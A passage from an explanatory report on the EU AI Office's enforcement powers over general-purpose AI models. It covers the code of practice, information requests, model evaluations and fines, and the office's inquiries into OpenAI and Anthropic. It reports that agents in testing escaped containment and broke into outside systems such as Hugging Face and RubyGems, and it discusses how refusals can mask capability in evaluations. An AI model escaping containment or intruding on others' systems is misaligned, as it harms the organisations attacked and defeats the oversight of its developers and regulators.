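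Meta's argument is strongest on external evaluators. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but allows them to do it all themselves. Under the code, a developer must bring in external evaluators before release unless an exception applies, and must give some external evaluators free access afterwards. The code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks also goes further than the wording of Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify when they must stop.

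The complaint about legal uncertainty also has some support. Many of the commitments require "state-of-the-art" methods, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond the best practice that developers currently accept. A company can follow that practice and still be unsure whether it has done enough.

Meta is right that the code contains steps that the Act does not spell out. But "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, because Meta was free to refuse those steps, which all concern duties that Article 55 already imposes. The code can still influence what the Commission expects from companies that rejected it. If Meta submits a gap analysis, for example, it has to explain why its own testing is adequate without the outside evaluators that the code calls for.

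### Did developers write their own rules?

The opposite criticism is that developers helped to shape the code and can still set their own standards under it. The companies' statements show they had some influence. OpenAI wrote that its safety work had helped in "informing the development of a workable Code of Practice". Anthropic wrote that the required frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023.

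This does not prove that developers controlled the drafting. The developers had years of practical experience with such frameworks, and the drafters also consulted civil society groups and independent experts. Google's complaints suggest the industry did not get everything it wanted. The drafters described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

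The more serious problem is that the code leaves much to each company's judgement. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what information is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can meet the requirements "while disclosing little". The code requires companies to justify their risk tiers, but she points out that it doesn't say what counts as an adequate justification.

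Her example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. In capability tests, Astra sometimes refused to carry out dangerous tasks, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done them. OpenAI cautiously counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model was capable but unwilling. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report that its model is less dangerous, perhaps in a lower risk tier, even if the two models behaved identically. The code's requirement to minimise underestimates gives the AI Office grounds to object, but only if its staff notice how the developer counted refusals and understand the effect.

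That takes expertise and time. The drafters recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI Safety unit, which had 38 in July 2026, according to Soares.

Fixed limits for all companies would make reports easier to compare, but they could soon be outdated as models and tests change. Martino Lena also doubts that regulators can set such limits. She proposes instead that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that each developer explain its choice at every point. The Office could then compare how companies treated refusals, for example, without prescribing one method.

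The next revision of the code could include such a list. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It would then invite the signatories to sign the new version, and they could decline.

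## How can the AI Office force a developer to hand over information or a model?

The AI Office can question a developer, demand documents, test a model, require changes and, through the Commission, fine the company. Each step is more severe than the last, but the Office does not always have to take them in order. For example, the Commission could fine a developer for having no copyright policy, without testing its model.

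The main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for model evaluations and fines. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission changed parts of the draft it published in March, so some legal commentary from the spring is out of date.

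National regulators do not share these powers, although under *Article 88* they can ask the Commission to use them. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national authorities enforce the rules and must cooperate on cross-border cases (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### Talking first

The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office has held these talks with developers since August 2025 and planned to intensify them once its powers began. It may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

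The Act also provides for a *structured dialogue*, which the Office may open before it requests information, access to a model or changes to a model. Before a model evaluation, the Office can use the dialogue to ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. A developer cannot insist on a dialogue, and the Act does not list a refusal to take part as a ground for a fine. But an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the company for the conduct under investigation.

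### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement or consult anyone first.

Others can prompt a request. A company that builds products on a model can complain about its provider, and the provider's own staff can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, if it gives good reasons and the request is proportionate.

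A national authority may also need information about a model. Suppose the Spanish authority is investigating a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, and cannot tell whether the cause is the tool itself or the American model it is built on. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can ask the AI Office for help if it has tried and failed to get information about the model. Within 30 days, the Office must supply the information it considers relevant.

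Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation sets a standard number of days for a reply. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm its investigation.

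The provider or its authorised representative in the EU must supply the information. Lawyers can answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong. Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer cannot withhold its training methods on that ground alone, though it can ask the Commission to keep them confidential.

### Must a developer answer a "simple request"?

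The Office sent its first requests in August 2026 and titled them "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This title is confusing because elsewhere in the Act a company is free to ignore a simple request.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* contains that other rule, which the Digital Omnibus added in 2026. The rule concerns AI systems, such as chatbots, and lets the Office ask for information by simple request or by decision. In a simple request, the Office must tell the company that it does not have to answer, though a company that answers untruthfully risks a fine. If the Office issues a decision, the company must answer.

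Article 91 makes no such distinction for models: the provider "shall supply the information requested". The legal briefing on Mondaq separates models from systems in the same way. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information, intentionally or through negligence (European Commission, *Article 101*). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reported that refusing a request is enough for a fine.

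A request to a model provider under Article 91 is binding, whatever its title. The request must state its legal basis, so the company can check it. OpenAI, for example, would have to answer a question about a GPT model under Article 91 but could decline a simple request about ChatGPT under Article 75a.

A company that ignored a request by mistake could still cite the letter's title in its defence, since the Commission has to show intention or negligence before imposing a fine. This defence would be weak unless the Commission also told the company in the letter that it did not have to reply.

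### When the Office can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate models for two purposes. The Office can check whether any provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only in models with systemic risk. For this second purpose, it does not have to request information first.

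Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no useful help with making nerve agents but supplies few test results. To check compliance, the Office would first request the missing results, and could test the model if the answer was inadequate. If the scientific panel issued an alert that the model was helping beginners make such weapons, the Office could test it without requesting information first. The Act mentions the panel's alert as a particular reason for an evaluation, but the Office can also evaluate a model without one.

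Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval. Its request to the provider for access must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

### What access can include

Article 92 mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation is more detailed, and requires any Commission demand for access to be made in a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. The decision can also set minimum requirements for the speed of the connection and the number of requests it can handle. These minimums matter because an evaluator with 100,000 test questions would need about six weeks if the API accepted only 100 an hour.

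The regulation lists several kinds of access, which would let evaluators do different things:

| Access to | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| An API | Send prompts and study the replies |
| Source code | Read the software used to build or run the model |
| Model weights | Run the model independently, or retrain it to see what it can do without its refusals |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the developer runs and protects the model |
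| The system's state during use | Observe and change what happens inside the system while the model answers |

The Commission can also demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and "internal access", which the regulation does not define. The developer must remove technical or other constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. These constraints could include a safety filter that blocks the evaluators' questions.

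The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check whether a training summary was complete, but it would have a much better case if it wanted to test how easily a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might work out what the Office suspected, or train its next model to do well on them. The March draft required developers to "disable and remove" such logging, according to PPC Land (2026). The final text only requires them to disable it.

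According to PPC Land, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called the draft's clause on employee access "inconsistent" and "provider-dependent". It wanted the Commission to demand only access that was necessary and proportionate. The objection is reasonable because engineers at one company may be able to download the weights while those at another cannot. The final text keeps the clause but limits it in a similar way, by requiring that access be appropriate to the evaluation.

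The association also complained that a provider could not contest the terms of access before having to comply, and the final regulation still has no special procedure for this. Providers do have more general rights under Article 94 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces to a 2019 EU regulation on product supervision. According to RGPD's *Article 94*, providers must be told about proceedings that affect them and can present their views and challenge decisions.

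A developer might also argue that the Commission exceeded its powers by including weights in the implementing regulation, which is only meant to supply details, because Article 92 does not mention them. The Commission could reply that Article 92 grants access to the model and that the weights are its main part. Even if the Commission is right, it would not necessarily receive a copy, because officials could examine the weights on the developer's own servers. The regulation leaves such conditions to each decision.

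### Who does the testing

The Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission normally chooses them through a public call for applications and can keep a standing list for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It also looks at earlier work for the Commission and at contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone with a recent contract could leave few candidates. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that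 few independent evaluators can assess the most advanced models. Developers also hire some of the same kinds of specialists for the outside tests in the code of practice.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. The provider can object in writing to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if the expert's independence is in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

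### Requiring changes or withdrawing a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as completing the technical documentation or appointing an EU representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if a model evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
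- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The Commission does not have to consult the AI Board before requesting these measures. The Act calls them requests, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine.

The first item in Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which sets out duties on systemic risk. If a developer failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55, but Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission order it to file the report. In practice, the Commission could demand the same facts through a request for information. Ordering the developer to add safeguards would be harder, because the Commission would first have to evaluate the model.

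Article 93 does not set a separate test for withdrawing or recalling a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could comply by cutting off customers in the EU. A recall would achieve much less if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order *interim measures* before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping the model off the market. If evidence emerged that a new model was helping people attack hospitals, the Commission could act before completing an evaluation.

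The power to order interim measures may face a legal challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such measures and Article 101 does not list disobeying them as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission could argue that interim measures are a faster use of its existing power to restrict a model.

### Settling with commitments

During a structured dialogue on measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

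For example, a developer might promise to add a filter that blocks certain biology questions and to let outside experts test it every three months. The Commission would get a result without years of litigation, and the developer would avoid a finding against it. But in Christoph's view, vague promises would suggest to other developers that the Office did not want a confrontation.

The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments. It is less clear whether the Commission can also fine the provider for the breach itself, because Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested", and the provider offered these commitments. For AI systems, Article 75c expressly allows fines for breaking binding commitments.

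### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a model provider on four grounds:

- breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it falsely or incompletely
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for a model evaluation.

The maximum is the same in each case:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

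The turnover is for the previous financial year and includes sales outside Europe. The 3% exceeds the fixed €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so the fixed amount applies below that level.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

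The fixed amount can be a larger share of a small developer's turnover. For a company with €300 million in annual turnover, €15 million is 5%. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The maximum fine of 7% of turnover mentioned in some reports, or €35 million, is for prohibited AI practices such as harmful manipulation, as Steptoe shows. A lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% applies when companies give authorities false information under the rules for AI systems. Neither maximum applies to the duties of model providers.

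The Commission would usually have reason to set a fine below the maximum. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. It also takes account of the provider's commitments, including those in the code of practice.

### The developer's defence

The Commission can request information and test a model without opening formal proceedings, so an information request does not mean it has decided to pursue a fine. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond.

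The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March draft allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence, and must be in an official EU language. English is one of them, so an American company would not have to translate its defence.

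After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they must not show it to the provider. If the Spanish travel firm had complained about OpenAI and attached its own confidential contracts, OpenAI's outside lawyers could read them, but its managers could not.

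The Commission can keep a document even from the outside lawyers if the harm from disclosure would probably outweigh its value to the defence. The right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

The Commission can ask a developer to mark confidential passages, justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version that others can read. If the developer does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has one week to object. The Commission can then decide to disclose the material, giving reasons, but it must notify the developer and wait at least another week before disclosing it.

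A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as another request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

### When the staff, weights and servers are in the United States

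If a developer in San Francisco refuses to give the Office access to weights on a server in Oregon, the Office cannot send officials to copy them. Articles 91 to 93 do not let it enter premises, seize equipment or compel engineers to attend an interview. The developer's EU representative does not have to hold a copy of the weights either.

The Office can use stronger powers when it investigates a developer's own products, such as a chatbot:

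| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Entering business premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Questioning staff on site | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The lack of daily penalties could matter in a long dispute. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in explaining how to set the amount, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the limit on daily penalties for AI systems would be about €5.5 million. If the same company refused access to a model, the Commission could impose a large fine and still not get the model.

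Collecting the money would be easier if the company had assets in Europe. The implementing regulation lets the Commission, or a member state acting at its request, enforce payment, but it gives American authorities no such role. A developer with offices and bank accounts in Dublin is therefore more exposed than one that sells to Europeans entirely from California.

The Commission's other threat is to remove the model from the EU market. This would give a developer with many European customers a strong reason to cooperate, but removing the model would also hurt those customers. The Frankfurt bank might have to replace the model behind its software at short notice. A company could leave the market voluntarily, but the Commission would generally still have five years to fine it for earlier infringements.

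Even a cooperative developer would keep considerable control if the evaluation took place on its servers. Its engineers would set up the connection, supply the version of the model and switch off the logging. Evaluators in Brussels could compare the model's answers with those ordinary customers receive, but they could not easily confirm that the logs were off. They would depend partly on the threat of fines and on staff willing to report deception. A US order could also prevent the developer from giving access.

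Inspecting a developer's European office might help the AI Office get information or a model. During an investigation of the company's chatbot, officials could copy data there and get help from the national police if the company obstructed them. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it finds for the purposes of the AI Act, and those purposes appear to include a case about the underlying model. The article also allows "remote" inspections and covers data "irrespective of the medium" that holds it. But it does not specify whether officials in Dublin could open files that employees there can reach on a server in Oregon.

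## What has the AI Office asked of American developers so far?

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office was publicly known to have used only one of them, the power to request information. It sent a first round of requests to developers in August. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models broke into other organisations' computers.

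### The first requests

Published accounts disagree about when the Commission sent the first round of requests. Mätzler gives 24 August 2026, but the legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), but it does not appear to have published when it sent them.

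The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, including in their dealings with the AI Office, so he was well placed to know. Also, 29 August was a Saturday. That weekend Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, wrote on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act, and the briefing may have mistaken the date of her post for that of the letters.

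Outsiders also cannot tell how many developers had to answer the safety questions. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that requests about model safety and security and about copyright had gone to more than 30 companies. But according to the briefing on Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, and the safety questions were a separate set.

Regnier would not name the recipients or say where they were based. He called the letters simple requests for information and said talks with all the companies were continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before these requests as very cooperative.

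### Questions about safety

In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen said the safety requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Next Web. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered "issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

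On security, the Office wants to know, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The briefing on Mondaq also mentions physical and human threats, which could include a burglar in a data centre or an employee who copies the weights.

Monitoring concerns what happens once the public can use a model. A developer that offers its model through an API can search requests for signs of misuse, but one that lets people download the weights cannot see what they do with their copies.

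Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

The code of practice also covers all three topics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter, so the Office should already be receiving their safety frameworks and model reports. But each company chooses what to tell the Office in those documents, while a request for information lets the Office ask its own questions. The Office can put the same questions to a developer that rejected the code, such as Meta, though it is not publicly known whether Meta received a request.

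The Office also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies, Virkkunen said in an interview on 9 October, reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) by the German news agency dpa. Neither she nor dpa named the companies.

In the same interview, Virkkunen said that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that terrorists could one day get hold of very capable models. She also saw a danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. She thought statements by some people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be marketing, but added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

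### Questions about training data

The AI Office sent the copyright requests to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal compliance talks with the Office, according to the briefing on Mondaq. It asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply the missing summaries.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March. These three did not necessarily receive the copyright questions in August, since a company already in compliance talks with the Office would not have fitted the description on Mondaq. Some of their models may also be old enough to have until August 2027 to comply.

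Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the five summaries they could find. Four passed, including one from Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and one for the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers argue that large companies can produce adequate summaries, since small teams already have.

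This is a good answer to complaints about the work involved, but it doesn't address the other reason for silence. A team that publishes its model openly has less to lose by naming its sources than a company that is fighting copyright claims in court or guarding its methods from competitors.

The Commission does not appear to have said how many companies have published summaries since August.

### Which incidents reached the AI Office

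The other line of questioning began with a series of incidents involving *AI agents*, systems that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code. During testing or training, agents got into computers or websites that their developers had not meant them to use.

| Developer | Outside body affected | When it became public | What reached the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
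| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 2026 | A private briefing before publication, and an incident report |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July 2026 | A private briefing before publication |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a registry of software packages | September 2026 | No formal report |
| OpenAI | A German-language website | By September 2026 | No formal report |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. The Brussels Times reported that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

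Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations.

On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. The companies would also supply more information, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is unclear from the officials' published remarks whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

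The RubyGems incident happened in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but independent security researchers made it public only in September. On 12 May the site stopped accepting new registrations for four days. Its operator, Ruby Central, said it also deleted over 500 malicious files, The Brussels Times reported. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had done so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

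A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September). Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed a report about Hugging Face but none about the German-language website, which its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum.

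The Brussels Times mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. It is unclear what, if anything, those two companies told the AI Office.

### Did OpenAI have to report the RubyGems incident?

The duty to report serious incidents already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is less clear whether RubyGems was a serious incident.

None of the four outcomes in the Act's definition clearly fits. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The registry reopened to new users after four days, so the disruption was not irreversible, even if a software registry counts as critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the malicious files caused serious harm to property, but it would first have to show that OpenAI's agents had put them there. OpenAI disputes the worst of the allegations.

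The Commission's guidelines give the AI Office a stronger argument, because they also count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents. The case looks much more like a cyberattack if the agents tried to exploit a security flaw than if they only used the site to get online. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and whether the Act covers incidents during testing is disputed.

If the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the five days began when OpenAI learned that its model was involved, and it is unclear when that was. If OpenAI first learned this from the researchers' account, published on 11 September, the deadline would have been 16 September, two days before Euractiv published the spokesperson's confirmation. If OpenAI already knew in the spring, it would have missed the deadline by months. A delay that long would also be hard to defend under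 the Act itself if the incident was serious.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty rather narrowly, since the one incident the company reported was apparently the most serious of three. That seems fair, but it does not show that OpenAI's interpretation is wrong, because the Act leaves so much room for a narrow reading.

The Commission had already urged developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models behaving unexpectedly and introduced an internal procedure for reporting them faster. The Commission said it was also talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they control their models.

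### From private briefings to formal questions

In July the AI Office could not yet compel answers, so it depended on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell it. One official said then, "We will see also if we need to follow up more formally". On 1 September, with the new powers in force, Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with both companies and took the incidents very seriously, but he would not confirm that either had received a formal request.

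Virkkunen told dpa on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both. The same day, she attended a special meeting that the scientific panel held on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the Office asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment (the barriers that keep it inside its test environment). It also asked whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

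The question about every instance of a containment breach covers more than the duty to report serious incidents. If the RubyGems case was a breach of containment, OpenAI had to include it in its answer, whether or not it had to report it in the spring. The Office can therefore get the facts without first showing that an incident was serious.

Other details of the inquiry come only from the press. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests because it judged those documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed this judgement. That explanation fits the sequence of events, but the Office might have wanted formal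 answers anyway, since the fines for false information apply to formal requests.

It is also unclear how many requests each company received. Both had received at least one by 9 October, but the panel only began contributing questions after its meeting that day. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports two requests per company, which would explain the timing. One could have been part of the general round in August and the other about the incidents. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the number.

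Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had not disclosed whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. The distinction would matter only if the Office had treated the agents as AI systems and written under Article 75a. Article 91 is the more likely basis, because the Commission's summary refers to models breaching containment and to enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI.

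The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has subpoenaed the same two companies for records on AI safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

### The replies and the prospect of formal proceedings

Both companies have replied. KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November, but again no other source confirms the date. The Commission has confirmed only that it has the replies. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

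The spokesperson was responding to Bloomberg's article of 4 December, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. In the latest account, from 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports no decision.

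The two statements are compatible, because officials can plan proceedings while colleagues are still reading the replies, and the spokesperson neither announced nor ruled out an investigation. But plans described by anonymous officials can change, particularly if the replies contain new information.

Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Such a case would rest on the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission would not have to prove that either company had failed to report a serious incident. This could matter most for Anthropic, which told the Commission about its three cases before the public knew of them. Its prompt disclosure would be a good defence against a charge of concealment, but would not show that it had taken enough care beforehand.

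The Commission would need to establish what each company knew about the risk before the tests. If OpenAI's agents had already left their environment in May, for example, the Commission could ask what the company had learned by July. OpenAI could answer that it did not yet know about RubyGems, or that the earlier episode had seemed harmless. The Office's question about changes to risk assessments covers only what the companies did after the tests, but their internal records from before the tests would probably reveal more.

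Opening proceedings would not amount to a finding that either company had broken the law, and both could still defend themselves before any fine.

### Powers that remain unused

The AI Office is not publicly known to have evaluated any model under Article 92. The spokesperson's statement that the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic rules out an evaluation of their models up to early December. For Google, Meta, xAI and the other developers, the only evidence is that no evaluation has been announced or reported. One could have begun without an announcement, although the Office would first have had to consult the AI Board.

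The Office is preparing to test models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, Mätzler notes. When the scientific panel met on 23 November, its members were still working out the scope of their first tasks, which include evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Office can test a model without the panel, but it would probably want the panel's advice on methods first.

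The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to an evaluation if the Office finds them insufficient. By prompting a model, evaluators could measure how good it is at breaking into computers, but not whether the company had secured its test environment in July or how often an agent had got out. To find that out, they would need access to the company's infrastructure and its records of past tests. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack offers a partial check on OpenAI's account, because it comes from the victim's own systems.

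The Commission has not announced any use of its other powers over general-purpose models either. It has not required a developer to add safeguards, restricted or withdrawn a model, ordered interim measures, made a company's commitments binding or imposed a fine.

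## Do the rules cover models still in testing or kept inside the company?

OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests when their agents broke into other organisations' computers. The European Commission believes the AI Act can apply to such tests. Some lawyers and four members of the European Parliament disagree. No court has ruled on the question, which could decide any case against the two companies.

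The dispute is about when a provider's duties begin. Under the *lifecycle reading*, which the Commission favours, they begin when the provider starts the main training run. Under the *market reading*, they begin when the model becomes available in the EU.

### The Commission's argument

The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

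Article 55 gives some support for applying the rules before release. It requires companies to manage the risks of developing a model, which they can hardly do if they start on the day of release. Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, expects providers to take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 uses similar words about cybersecurity.

Neither recital defines when a lifecycle starts. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the starting point, and they exclude smaller experimental runs before the main one. The Commission chose a broad definition because developers constantly rework their models, for example by merging the weights of several, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

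The Commission's best evidence is probably Article 52, because the duty to notify the Commission of a model above the computation threshold can arise before training starts. That duty would make little sense if the Act ignored every model still in development. But notifying the Commission of a model is a much narrower duty than managing its risks, and Article 52 does not show that the duty to manage risks starts as early.

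### Does an escape change anything?

The Commission claims less authority than the lifecycle reading would allow. The New Indian Express reported on 6 October that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said it could enforce the Act against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. He gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

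An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

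This condition is hard to find in the Act. The definition of systemic risk mentions a significant impact on the EU market, but it describes the risks that providers must manage and does not determine which models the Act covers. Nothing in Article 2 makes the duties apply because a model has escaped. If they already apply from the start of training, the Commission does not need to wait for an escape.

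The condition makes more sense as a statement of priorities. On this reading, the Commission thinks the duties already apply during testing but will step in only when a test causes trouble outside. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to want such a rule, but it does not prove that the Act contains one.

### The argument from the market

Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model in testing may not legally be a general-purpose model. Recital 97 adds that providers' duties apply "once" their models are on the market.

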